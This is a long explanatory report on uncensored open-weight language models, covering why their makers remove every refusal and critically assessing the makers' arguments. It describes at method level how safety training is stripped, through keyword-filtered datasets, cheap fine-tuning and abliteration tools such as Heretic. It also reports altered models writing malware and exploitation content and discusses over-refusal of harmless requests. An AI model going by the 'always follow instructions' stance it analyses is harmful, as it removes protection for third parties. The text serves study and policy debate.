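# Why uncensored community models remove all refusals instead of selected ones

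## What refusals are and what an uncensored release changes

An uncensored release is a published language model that someone has altered in an attempt to end its refusals. A refusal is a reply in which a model declines a request it could have answered. Makers of uncensored releases start from an open-weight model, one whose weights (the numerical parameters that determine its output) anyone can download, run and alter. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma are common starting points. Many of the makers are hobbyists, and they mostly publish on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Some object only to particular refusals, such as those on politics or on sex in fiction, but few of them try to remove only those. Makers usually aim for a model that refuses no requests, including those about weapons and child abuse.

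### How a model learns to refuse

Every such model began as a base model, a network that a developer trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given a question, a base model may answer it or continue with more questions, as in an exam paper. It does not consistently refuse any kind of request.

Developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further, usually in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example conversations until its replies resemble those in the examples. Preference training usually comes next. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and the developer uses the ratings to steer further training (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). Direct preference optimisation is a simpler method that trains the model directly on data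 about which replies people prefer. The open assistants Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 both went through supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and then a round of reinforcement learning.

Models learn to refuse at these same stages. Some example conversations pair a harmful request with a reply that declines it, and raters can rate a refusal of such a request higher than a helpful answer. The American radio network NPR reported in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (May 2026) that the big AI companies employ large numbers of workers to teach models when and how to refuse. Developers also write attacks, which are requests designed to get around the training, and train the model to decline those too.

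Safety training gives a model a tendency to refuse harmful requests, which is less orderly than a rule. *Mood Matters* (2026), a study of grammar and refusal, found that adjusting an internal feature that tracks sentence structure, and has no clear connection with harm, could control whether a model refused. The study concluded that safety training does not teach a simple rule of refusing whenever a request is harmful. The model responds to a combination of conditions, including harmful meaning and the form of the sentence. The training data may partly explain this. Commands made up between 81% and 87% of the Olmo 3 data, depending on the stage, and between 60% and 82% of Tulu 3's.

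The training method matters as well as the data. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training three open-weight models to refuse: supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written reasoning that justifies each safety decision, and a form of preference training. The models trained on written reasoning computed their refusals differently from the others. But no single method spread refusals beyond a few fragile components, preserved general ability, and also made refusals correctable through small, targeted edits. A hobbyist would need something close to that last property to remove some refusals and leave others alone.

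### Hazard, value and false refusals

The refusals this training produces differ in purpose. A hazard refusal is meant to prevent serious harm to others, as when a model declines to write working ransomware. A value refusal rests on contested taste, morals or politics, as when a model declines to write an explicit love scene between two adults for a novelist. A false refusal is a refusal of a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on reducing such errors, gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is a programmer's ordinary way of asking how to stop a running program.

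False refusals are largely a by-product of training models to refuse harmful requests. When developers strengthen that training, a model may also start to reject more harmless requests that look similar. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) proposes that the model learns to treat the harmless wording in harmful training examples as a cue to refuse, along with the harmful part. For example, a request for step-by-step instructions for building a bomb shares most of its wording with a request for instructions for building a bookshelf. In a comparison of a model's internal states, the harmless requests it rejected were closer to these cues than the harmless requests it accepted were.

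The line between hazard and value is a matter of judgement, and two people who accept the same definitions will still classify some cases differently. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) tested altered models with unsafe requests involving election disinformation, criminal instruction and regulatory evasion. A user who sees a model's caution about elections as political bias would not group election disinformation with criminal instruction.

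The wording of a refusal does little to show which kind it is. A model can answer "I can't help with that" to the requests about the ransomware, the love scene and the Python process alike. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorted refusals by the reason the model gave and found that three of the older models usually gave none. Refusals without a reason made up 92% of those from OpenAI's GPT-4o, 77% from the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models and 68% from the larger. Most of the newer models did give a reason, generally an ethical one (92% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6). An ethical reason is more informative than none, but a model can give one for refusing to write erotica as easily as for refusing to explain a bomb.

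The word "can't" is ambiguous. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), a taxonomy of the refusals in public training datasets, separates replies in which the model should not answer from those in which it cannot, for instance because the question concerns an event later than its training data. Only the first kind counts as a refusal in the sense used above, but both kinds can share the same wording. Researchers use this shared wording to count refusals quickly. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), a study of false refusals, searched the start of each reply for stock openings such as "sorry", "I cannot" and "it is not ethical". This kind of search does not record what the refusals were about.

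### Why anyone with the weights can undo them

Users reach a closed model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, only through its developer's service. The developer can update, restrict or withdraw the model, and can add separate filters that check inputs and outputs. An open-weight model is a file that nobody can recall once it is public, as the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point points out in a July 2026 article on terrorist misuse. The file does not include the developer's filters. The developer may have kept some dangerous knowledge out of the model, but otherwise the main safeguard left is the refusal behaviour in the weights, which the user now effectively controls.

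Training makes a model refuse by changing its weights, and more training can change them again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the undoing of earlier safety training among the risks particular to open-weight models. Undoing it takes little money or data. Sokhansanj cites one team that removed most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200, and another that needed 100 hand-picked examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card to make Llama 2 comply with nearly every unsafe request it had previously refused. Developers have tried to build models that resist this, including by making them "unlearn" harmful material so that further training will not bring it back, but Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse the unlearning.

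None of this requires the company that made the model to cooperate or even know about it. Releasing weights openly also has benefits, which is why few people in the field argue for ending the practice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that open-weight models distribute power and make safety research easier, and warns in the same passage that they can be modified arbitrarily and spread irreversibly.

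### What makers change, and what a jailbreak leaves alone

Makers of uncensored releases mainly use two methods. One is to fine-tune the model on a refusal-filtered dataset, a set of training conversations with the refusals removed. The other is abliteration, which edits the weights without retraining to suppress the internal signal associated with refusing. Some makers also merge an altered model with another one, usually to gain an ability the altered model lacks.

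A jailbreak is a prompt, such as a role-play, a cipher or a poem, worded so that an unaltered model gives an answer it would normally withhold. It doesn't change the model, so the next user meets the same refusals, and the provider may be able to block the prompt. An uncensored release changes the model's weights, so every later user gets the change without needing any skill at prompting. People often confuse the two. For example, NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, gave members of the US Congress a workshop on altered models under the heading of "jailbroken" AI.

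### How many there are

The fullest count is in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, which the AI security company 10a Labs published in September 2026. Its definition is close to the one above and covers techniques that intentionally remove the refusal behaviour in a model's weights, but not filters outside the model. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face with 55 keywords, including Chinese and Japanese terms, and reviewed everything that 15 known prolific makers had published. This produced 17,727 candidate repositories (a repository is the page and files under which an account publishes a model or dataset). 10a Labs then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the candidates, and the model rejected about 30% as irrelevant.

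The rest included 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 repackaged copies, all published between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with a few hundred merged models and datasets. At least 1,055 accounts were producers, meaning they had altered a model themselves, and 61% of these had published only one. The 22 most prolific accounts published 31% of the originals.

The copies come mainly from redistributors, accounts that compress an altered model so that it runs on an ordinary computer. 10a Labs found at least 1,011 redistributors, three of which accounted for 52% of all the copies. Redistributors don't do any uncensoring themselves, so the copies reflect the producer's decision about which refusals to remove. The average original has 2.4 copies, which remain if Hugging Face takes the original down. The producer's decision is therefore the one to explain, and most producers have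 made it only once.

These figures are estimates. GPT-5 classified each repository in one pass and no human checked a sample, so nobody knows how many of the 3,471 are uncensored models or how many others the search missed. The count is of repositories, so the same weights can appear more than once. The search for models covered only Hugging Face. 10a Labs did not sort the releases by which refusals their makers had set out to remove, so the count indicates the size of the field but not how rare selective removal is within it.

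Later figures are rougher. NPR reported at the end of May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. The journalist Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that by July more than 6,500 had the tags "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". (Heretic is a program that automates abliteration.) Both totals are lower than the 11,635 originals and copies that 10a Labs had found by March. The number of models probably didn't fall; the later counts were probably narrower, since a count by tag misses any model whose uploader did not use one.

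### The aim and the result

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that it "turns a model into an answering machine." That fairly describes what most makers want, but it overstates what they get. The altered models that Sokhansanj tested complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, against 19.2% for unaltered ones. Of two altered models in the CTC at West Point article, one complied with every request and the other with 89%.

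If a maker had deliberately kept refusals of hazardous requests, the model would decline to write ransomware but agree to write a love scene. If the maker tried to remove every refusal, any that remains is one the method missed, and it may just as easily concern the love scene as the ransomware. This report therefore has to explain why makers who object to some refusals don't choose which ones to remove, and why the refusals that survive in their models are there by accident.

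## WizardLM-Uncensored: deleting refusals from the training data

In 2023 the developer Eric Hartford published WizardLM-Uncensored, a family of models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. They are retrained versions of WizardLM, an open assistant built on Meta's LLaMA. Hartford's blog post *Uncensored Models* explains the method, which is to delete the refusals from the training data and train the model again. Someone had already filtered the data for Vicuna, another open assistant, and Hartford adapted their script to work on WizardLM's.

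### Refusals copied from ChatGPT

LLaMA was a base model, so anyone who wanted an assistant had to fine-tune it on example conversations, often tens of thousands of them. Many open projects, including Vicuna and WizardLM, trained on ChatGPT's answers instead of writing their own. WizardLM used 70,000 instructions that a language model had produced by rewriting simpler ones, with answers from gpt-3.5-turbo, the OpenAI model that then powered ChatGPT.

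ChatGPT declined some of the instructions, and its refusals went into the training file along with its answers. A model trained on the file learned when to refuse and how to word the refusal. Hartford compares this to a big brother teaching a little brother.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (May 2023) supports this account. It found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style much more readily than its knowledge. That style included avoiding toxic language and refusing questionable requests. WizardLM's refusals therefore reflected OpenAI's policy, which WizardLM's makers had not written. Hartford points out that people outside OpenAI did not know all the reasons behind that policy. A developer who wanted to keep only the well-founded refusals had no record of which ones those were.

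Hartford's example of an inherited refusal is a word puzzle. It asks the model to imagine being a spy who has to hide the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in the last letters of a list of five quotes about success, without alarming any AI system that might be watching. ChatGPT replied that it could not assist in illegal or unethical activities, "including espionage". This is a false refusal, because the puzzle puts nobody at risk. A useful reply would have pointed out that the puzzle has no solution, since the message has thirteen letters and the list has only five quotes.

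### What the word list deleted

Hartford planned to remove as many refusals and "biased answers" as possible from WizardLM's training data, then fine-tune LLaMA on the rest exactly as WizardLM's makers had on the full set. WizardLM-Uncensored is therefore a second WizardLM trained on less data, whereas most later uncensored releases are edited copies of a finished model.

In *Comparing two training datasets using sqlite-utils* (May 2023), the programmer Simon Willison set the two training files side by side. The original has 70,000 examples and Hartford's version has 54,974, so the filter deleted 15,026, or about 21%. (Hartford's file has "unfiltered" in its name, although it is the one that went through the filter.)

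Willison looked at random samples of the deleted examples and found some that seemed to have been deleted by accident. One instruction asked for the most frequent digit in a text but did not supply the text. ChatGPT apologised and asked for it, and the filter deleted the exchange. Willison then found the filter script, which drops any example whose reply includes a word or phrase from a long list. The list includes "I'm sorry," and "I cannot assist", which appears in the reply to the spy puzzle. Other entries, such as "respectful", "morally" and "I am an", have no particular connection with refusing. The script would delete a reply that advised a tenant to send the landlord a respectful letter, or a sample job application containing "I am an experienced nurse".

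Entries like "morally" are presumably there to catch the biased answers, but a script of this kind can only detect vocabulary. A commenter on Hartford's post asked how anyone could identify a biased answer automatically, and whether the model would simply have Hartford's bias instead. There is also a complaint that the list includes terms such as "LGBT" and "feminism". Neither is among the ten entries Willison quotes, but he quotes only part of the list. If the complaint is right, the filter also deleted ordinary answers about those subjects, and a model meant to be free of political bias lost training material on politically contested topics in particular.

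Willison did not count how many of the 15,026 deleted examples were refusals. ChatGPT is unlikely to have refused one in five requests when most were everyday tasks, so the filter probably deleted many examples that were not refusals.

These extra deletions did little harm for Hartford's purpose. A model trained on 55,000 other examples loses little from a missing question about digits, but every refusal left in the data trains it to refuse. A long list therefore made sense, even though it deleted some examples by mistake. A maker who wanted to keep hazard refusals would have to filter more carefully, since deleting one of those would also be a mistake.

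### What sorting by subject would take

The script checks only the replies, and a refusal to write ransomware can contain the same "I cannot assist" as the refusal of the spy puzzle. Removing refusals selectively would require labeling each one by subject and deciding which subjects to keep.

*Cannot or Should Not?*, a taxonomy of refusals in public training data, gives an idea of how much work it takes to sort refusals. Its team sorted 8,650 of them into 16 categories. GPT-4o proposed the labels, and one of eight people checked each refusal and corrected any wrong labels. In a harder test, four people labelled the same 501 refusals without seeing each other's answers. All four chose the same category for only 27%, and for another 10% they chose at least four different categories between them. The team had picked the 501 for variety, so a typical batch would probably cause less disagreement.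 But many refusals gave no reason, so the annotators had to infer one from the request. Hartford's data also came from ChatGPT, so a labeller would probably have had the same problem there.

Even labels that everyone agreed on might not match the distinctions a hobbyist cares about. The taxonomy's "not safe for work" category, for example, covers sexually explicit, racist and violent content, so someone who wanted to allow erotica but not racist abuse would have to sort that category again.

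The team also found no refusals concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in the public data. They did not search WizardLM's file, but if it was similar, a maker who wanted to keep refusals about these weapons might have found none there. In that case, deleting selectively would not have helped, and the maker would have had to write new examples of refusing and add them.

Selective removal was still possible. In December 2024, about a year and a half after WizardLM-Uncensored, the same team released classifiers that label refusals automatically and suggested using them to adjust datasets of this kind. Even with a classifier, the maker has to decide borderline cases, such as how to classify election disinformation. And if the research on refusal triggers is right, the refusals left in the data would still cause the model to refuse some similar but harmless requests.

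Hartford left it to other people to decide what the model should refuse. The model card (description page) for *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored*, which Hartford now publishes under the account name QuixiAI, states the aim as a model without built-in alignment, so that others can add alignment "of any sort" separately. This is an early form of what Hartford calls composable alignment. It calls for deleting every refusal, whatever its subject, because any left in would interfere with the values the next user supplies.

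### What filtering leaves behind

Deleting refusals removes examples of declining without adding examples of complying. ChatGPT wrote all the replies in WizardLM's data, so if it refused a request for ransomware and the filter deleted that refusal, the data contained no example of how to respond to the request. The finished model's response to such a request depends on the general habit of answering requests that it learned from the other examples, and on LLaMA's existing tendencies.

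Hartford knew this. The card for a later version, cognitivecomputations' *WizardLM-1.0-Uncensored-Llama2-13b*, says that LLaMA "has inherent ethical beliefs", so there is no such thing as a "truly uncensored" model. It says only that this model will be more compliant than the WizardLM it replaces.

LLaMA does refuse some harmful instructions, though "beliefs" is a strong word for this. *base llms refuse too*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of three base models on 100 harmful instructions. One was the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, from which Hartford had trained the smallest WizardLM-Uncensored. It refused about half of the instructions. The three models refused 48% on average, while their chat versions refused 90%.

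LLaMA's training text predates ChatGPT's release, so LLaMA cannot have copied these refusals from ChatGPT. LLaMA's refusals also tended to be short and blunt, while Vicuna, its chat version, gave long moral explanations. Some of LLaMA's refusals amounted to saying that it did not understand or did not know how. One commenter on the post guesses that base models refuse so often because sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that" are extremely common on the internet.

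These figures are rough because the test counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase, and LLaMA's replies were sometimes so poor that it just repeated the instruction. The refusal rate also depends heavily on the wording around the instruction. Pythia, another base model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labeled a user and an assistant, and all of them when the prompt also described the assistant as helpful and polite.

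Even so, the test makes Hartford's warning credible. A filter can keep ChatGPT's refusals out of the fine-tuning data, but it doesn't affect what the base model learned earlier. The base model's refusals are no better chosen than the ones the filter deletes, because they reflect whatever patterns of refusing were common in its training text. Fine-tuning on tens of thousands of answers presumably weakens them, but Hartford did not measure by how much. The blog post describes only one trial, a request for an obscene insult. ChatGPT declined, and Hartford says WizardLM-Uncensored is much more willing to supply one.

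### How far filtered datasets spread

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, surveyed the datasets behind uncensored models on Hugging Face. They distinguish de-aligned datasets, which have refusals filtered out, like Hartford's, from toxic datasets, which contain harmful content for the model to imitate. By July 2025 they had identified 161 de-aligned datasets and 398 toxic ones. They traced 183 models to de-aligned datasets and 454 to toxic ones.

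| Kind of dataset | How it works | Datasets found | Models traced to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-aligned | Removes refusals and moralising | 161 | 183 |
| Toxic | Adds examples of harmful content | 398 | 454 |

The true numbers of models are probably higher. Lin and colleagues found 1,620 uncensored models that their makers had trained or fine-tuned, but only 637 of the models they found came with a list of the datasets used.

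The filters that other makers published resembled Hartford's. Lin and colleagues found eight scripts, used to produce 12 of the de-aligned datasets, and all eight worked by matching keywords. Together they contained 227 phrases, including "adhere to ethical guidelines" and "harmful to human beings". Most of the other makers did not publish a script, so how they filtered is less certain. The descriptions of 36 of the 161 datasets stressed that the maker had removed alignment-related conversations from existing data. Another 53 combined datasets that somebody had already filtered. Anyone who trains on a combined dataset gets the effects of several word lists, probably without having read any of them.

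A single filtered dataset can also reach many models. Lin and colleagues encountered Capybara most often, in 87 uncensored models. Its makers had deliberately removed alignment content from it. Hartford's own releases stayed popular for some time. WizardLM-13B-Uncensored ranked tenth by "likes" among the more than 11,000 uncensored models in the survey, although that ranking also includes base models that never had safety training. By July 2026 it had only 183 downloads a month. Safety researchers also used a related model, Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, to generate the harmful instructions in AdvBench, a widely used test of whether models refuse.

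Toxic datasets contain examples of a model complying, which filtering cannot supply. They can also focus on one subject, and makers have produced models specifically for erotic role-play or for hacking. But training on one subject may weaken refusals on others too. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a set of tools for measuring what happens when safeguards are removed, cites earlier work showing that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the data are harmless. A dataset of erotic stories may make a model better at erotica, but it has no examples that train the model to keep refusing to write malware.

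Lin and colleagues also tested some of the models on 55 harmful prompts each, counting a reply as compliant if it contained none of the 227 phrases from the makers' own filters. In one comparison, the 12 trained or fine-tuned models complied with 78% of the prompts, compared with 21% for the models they were based on. These 12 could include models trained on toxic data, so the result doesn't show how well filtering works by itself.

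The results by subject cover 84 uncensored models, made by every method. They complied with 89% of prompts about malware but only 40% of those about adult content, the lowest figure of the eleven subjects. There were only five prompts per subject, so the exact figures may depend on their wording. Sexual role-play was among the most common uses that makers advertised, and malware was much less common. If makers had been choosing which refusals to keep, they would probably not have kept more for adult content than for malware.

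### What replaced it

Filtering requires the original training conversations. WizardLM's were public, so Hartford could edit them and repeat the training. Most developers keep theirs private, as *Cannot or Should Not?* notes, so a hobbyist who wants to uncensor a newer model usually has no file to filter. The hobbyist can also fine-tune a finished model on someone else's filtered data, but training takes time and equipment. Hartford's run for the smallest model took roughly 26 hours on four rented data-centre processors.

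Abliteration, which became available in 2024, needs only a model's weights. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) credits it with letting people remove refusals with few resources, partly because fully automated tools are now public. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* compared it directly with fine-tuning and found that it took less computing power and did less damage to the quality of answers to harmless, open-ended questions. By July 2025, Lin and colleagues had found 548 abliterated models, three times as many as they could trace to de-aligned datasets. A year later, *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) called abliteration the "standard recipe" behind popular uncensored models.

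Switching from deleting training examples to abliteration also removed one way to choose which refusals to keep. Hartford could at least have read through the 15,026 deleted examples and put some of them back, but someone who abliterates a model has no such file to read.

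## The arguments for removing every refusal

Makers of uncensored releases also defend removing every refusal on principle. Hartford gave four reasons in the 2023 post about WizardLM-Uncensored, and Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, gave several more to NPR in 2026. Some of these arguments apply as much to refusing to explain how to make a bomb as to refusing to write a love scene, but others give no reason for removing the bomb refusal.

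| Argument | Who makes it | Refusals it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| A machine should obey its owner | Hartford | All |
| Models are tools, like search engines | Weidmann | All |
| Every culture and faction deserves its own model | Hartford | Value refusals |
| A few companies decide what is acceptable | Weidmann | Mainly value refusals |
| Refusals block legitimate work | Hartford | Value and false refusals, and hazard refusals for a few specialists |
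| Groups need a model without built-in values to build on | Hartford | Value refusals; hazard refusals only if they are not neutral |
| The powerful should not be the only ones with unrestricted models | Weidmann | Refusals that withhold a useful power |

### Ownership and tools

Hartford writes, "My toaster toasts when I want," and says the same of a car, a lighter and a knife. In Hartford's view, a model running on someone's own computer should likewise answer its owner's questions without arguing. According to Heretic's home page, altered models will "always follow your instructions". Weidmann compared AI models to search engines and told NPR that criminal use is "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools".

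These arguments apply whatever the request is about. If a machine should do whatever its owner wants, a model that refuses to write ransomware is as faulty as one that refuses to write erotica. Anyone who accepts this ownership argument has no reason to distinguish between kinds of refusal, so it fits the makers' practice of removing all refusals better than the other arguments do.

The comparison with cars and knives is weaker than it looks, because the law limits how people may use both. Hartford could answer that the law restricts the driver rather than the car, since most cars can exceed the speed limit. The post ends by telling readers that they are responsible for what they do with a model's output. On this view, the law should deal with misuse after it happens, and the manufacturer should not try to prevent it through design.

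The comparison with search engines is also imperfect. Their operators remove some results, such as child abuse images, so an information tool can still have limits. A search engine also finds existing pages, while a model can write a new program on request. The law firm Akerman summarised a test in which a *Financial Times* journalist used Heretic to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes. The altered model then produced working malware.

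### Whose values

Hartford says ChatGPT's alignment follows American popular culture and law, with a liberal and progressive bias. Other countries have other cultures, and Hartford says that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserve their own model. Hartford denies that there is one correct alignment, and adds that even if there were, it would not have to be OpenAI's. Weidmann similarly complained to NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and finds the resulting intellectual climate stifling.

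This is a good argument against many value refusals, since people do disagree about erotica, religion and party politics. It is a weak argument against refusing to help with nerve gas, because Christians and Muslims don't disagree about whether a stranger should get help making it, nor do Democrats and Republicans. They may disagree about less extreme hazards. Building a gun at home for personal use is a lawful hobby in much of the United States and a serious crime in Britain, so a refusal to explain it looks like a political position in the United States and a safety measure in Britain. Such disagreements shrink the category of hazard refusals but don't eliminate it.

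People who followed the argument consistently would also build models with different refusals. For example, a conservative Christian group's model might refuse to write erotica, while a secular group's might not. A single model that refuses nothing would suit neither group without further work, so Hartford needs the separate argument about composable alignment.

### Legitimate work and curiosity

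Hartford's main example of legitimate work is a novel whose characters commit rape, torture and murder, as in *Game of Thrones*. Another example is erotic role-play, which Hartford calls fair and legal whether or not other people approve. One commenter replied that the principles were a cover and that Hartford just wanted the role-play. Even if that were true, erotic role-play would require removing only the refusals about sex.

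In the third example, curiosity, Hartford does defend answering a hazardous question. Hartford argues that wanting to know how to build a bomb is "completely different" from building and using one, and that the knowledge is not illegal. This fairly describes most people who ask. But a model usually cannot tell the curious person from the bomber, so it gives both the same answer.

The distinction between knowing and doing also fails for some requests, because the model's output is more than information. According to Akerman, an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced child exploitation content. The code is ready to use, and producing the exploitation content is itself wrong.

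Hartford concedes part of this in the same post, which says that spreading information about making bombs and methamphetamine "is not a worthy goal" and that a popular chatbot on a public website should resist giving dangerous answers. Hartford therefore accepts some refusals of dangerous requests in a public service but objects to them in a model on a private computer, so the argument again depends on ownership. It also overlooks that private users download the model from a public website.

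Some legitimate work requires hazardous answers. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without guardrails can help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, said police might use one to simulate possible terrorist attacks, which a model that refuses to discuss attacks couldn't do. These examples support giving unrestricted models to investigators and researchers, but they don't by themselves justify publishing one for everyone.

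### Unrestricted models for the powerful

Weidmann also told NPR that if powerful people have unrestricted models and nobody else does, this "will lock in power structures forever". Anyone who accepts this argument will object to reserving unrestricted models for approved institutions, since those are often the powerful ones. Weidmann is working to keep Heretic available in case sites such as Hugging Face take abliterated models down.

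The argument is strongest where a refusal withholds something that would help people protect themselves. A small company that cannot get a model to look for flaws in its software is at a disadvantage against an attacker who can. The argument is much weaker for child abuse material, which does not help ordinary people protect themselves. Removing refusals also does not make defenders and attackers equal. NPR reported that the most capable closed models were still ahead of open ones, by less than a year, and that companies using closed models to find and fix flaws might keep an advantage over attackers using open ones.

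Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* makes a more modest case for open access. Open weights give startups, teachers and governments tools they could not otherwise get, and let independent researchers examine AI systems directly. Most of those benefits remain if the model refuses to help with a chemical weapon. The article also warns that one major misuse could turn the public against open models. So someone who shares Weidmann's aim could have a reason to keep the refusals that guard against mass killing.

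### Composable alignment

Hartford's fourth argument is for composable alignment, in which each user or group adds its own values to a model. A developer would publish a model that refuses nothing, and a church or school would then add the limits it wanted. Hartford argues that without an unaligned base there is "nothing to build alignment on top of".

The proposal needs a neutral starting point, and value refusals would get in the way. A group of romance novelists, for example, would have to undo OpenAI's policy on sex before adding its own. But if nearly every group wants a model to refuse to help with bombs, leaving those refusals in saves each group the trouble of putting them back. To justify removing them, Hartford would also have to show that no set of hazard refusals is neutral, and the post contains no argument for that.

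Keeping some refusals means somebody has to decide what counts as a hazard, and the example of homemade guns shows that the decision can be political. The remaining hazard refusals might also cause false refusals, which every group would then have to deal with. But a model that helps with everything isn't neutral either. When a user's wishes conflict with another person's safety, it favours the user until someone adds a limit.

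A larger problem is that composable alignment leaves users to add the limits themselves. A religious group that wants a model to reflect its beliefs has every reason to add them. But hazard refusals protect other people from the user, and a person planning an attack would leave them out. Defenders of the proposal can reply that the same person could strip the refusals from an ordinary open-weight model in minutes. If so, leaving hazard refusals in place stops only people who are deterred by a small obstacle. That may still be useful, since many people who ask for dangerous help do so on impulse or without much skill.

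Removing refusals may not produce a neutral model. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* compared models' choices before and after abliteration, using 21,600 decisions under uncertainty, and found that the edit affected decisions as well as refusals. A group that built on an abliterated model would inherit those changes without choosing them.

There is little sign that groups are adding values back. Most of the releases that 10a Labs counted were repackaged copies, so most of the visible work on uncensored models after their release is making them easier to run. A church or a political party could be training its own version privately, which a search of Hugging Face would miss. The closest match to Hartford's proposal is a commercial product from abliteration.ai. According to its home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, the company offers businesses an unrestricted model and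 a separate system for setting their own rules. Its advertised customers are security testers, researchers and defence contractors, rather than the religious and political groups that Hartford had in mind.

### Harm to other people

The main objection to removing hazard refusals is that these refusals protect people who don't own the model and had no say in its release. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Stephen Casper points to existing victims of offenders who use open image generators to make sexual deepfakes, including of children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, has observed that these offenders prefer open models because the models run offline, where hardly anyone can moderate or detect what they produce. This evidence concerns image generators, but an altered language model has the same attraction.

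There is less evidence about language models. NPR reported that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research how much explosive it would take to destroy Trump Tower. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended Heretic to a user who wanted AI to make scam calls. Neither case shows that an altered model made a crime possible. Better evidence will be hard to get, because a model's developers cannot see what people ask it on their own computers.

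Hartford answers that the user is responsible. A user who commits a crime is responsible for it, but the person who supplied the means may be responsible too. Holding the user responsible also doesn't protect the victim before the crime happens.

A better reply is that removing refusals from a weak model does little harm, because the model has little dangerous knowledge. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* defines the "safety gap" as the difference in a model's dangerous capabilities with and without its safeguards. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* similarly distinguishes capability, which limits how much a model could help a terrorist, from guardrails, which affect how much of that help it gives. The reply was reasonable in 2023, when Hartford was working with small models that often got things wrong, but it becomes less convincing as open models improve.

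Developers could also leave dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. Christ Church, Oxford, reported that researchers from the University of Oxford, EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute did this by filtering the training data, and that the resulting models resisted later attempts to make them harmful. Such a model doesn't need to refuse a question about a biological weapon, because it can't answer it well. This largely avoids the complaint about ownership, since the model isn't refusing an instruction. But only the original developer can filter the training data, and filtering suits specialised subjects such as biological threats better than scams or abuse, which require little rare knowledge.

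Hunter objects to the models' tone. Hunter told NPR that some abliterated models are cheerful and respond to a violent plan with something like "Oh, what a great idea to create this bomb". Hunter worries that a model might encourage a person with no other social contact to go further. Weidmann's comparison to a search engine doesn't address this, because a search engine doesn't praise its users. A defender could reply that refusals are not a complete protection, since unaltered chatbots also encourage people, and some parents have accused them of encouraging their children to harm themselves. Still, a refusal is one of the few points at which a model stops agreeing with the user, and an uncensored release is meant to have none. Hunter was describing how the models behave in demonstrations, so it is unclear how often they have influenced anyone.

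These risks are harder to dismiss because the models are so widely distributed. Alice (2026) counted over 3.5 million downloads of models tagged "abliterated" on Hugging Face. One person can download many models, so the number of people may be much smaller, and Alice sells safety testing, so it has an interest in the problem looking large. But even if only a tiny share of the downloads went to dangerous people, that could be a considerable number.

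An individual maker can also use the number of releases already available as an excuse. If thousands of models will explain how to build a bomb, keeping that refusal in one more release prevents very little. Each maker can be roughly right about this for their own release, but the supply that makes it true comes from all their releases together.

### What the word "censorship" does

Heretic's makers describe it as a tool that removes "censorship (aka 'safety alignment')", according to Futurism. The phrase equates safety alignment with censorship. Most people think censorship is wrong unless there is a special reason for it, so if every refusal is censorship, a maker has to justify keeping a refusal but not removing one. Someone who calls the same refusal a safety feature would expect a justification for removing it.

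The word "censorship" fits some refusals well, such as when a model won't discuss a government's crimes and so keeps information from people for political reasons. It is a poor fit for a refusal to write ransomware, because the model is turning down a task and nobody loses the chance to read or publish anything. Even real censorship can be justified. Most countries ban child abuse images, and few people who campaign against censorship want that ban lifted.

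Removing every refusal spares a model's maker from having to defend a list of forbidden subjects. A maker who opposes censorship could still keep some refusals, but would have to draw up such a list and defend it to users, many of whom chose an uncensored model because they dislike these lists. The maker would also be deciding what is acceptable, which is what Weidmann objects to in the big AI companies.

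Some makers think refusals have a purpose. In *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*, Labonne (2024) calls the chat versions of Llama 3 "heavily censored" but also calls their refusals "crucial for preventing misuse", and complains only that refusing makes the models less flexible. Yet the guide explains how to make a model respond to "all types of prompts", not how to keep the refusals that prevent misuse and remove the rest. This probably has more to do with the method than with Labonne's opinions. Labonne was applying a discovery by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models and found in each a single direction of internal activity that controlled refusal. The technique built on that finding had no separate setting for misuse.

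## Abliteration: why different refusals disappear together

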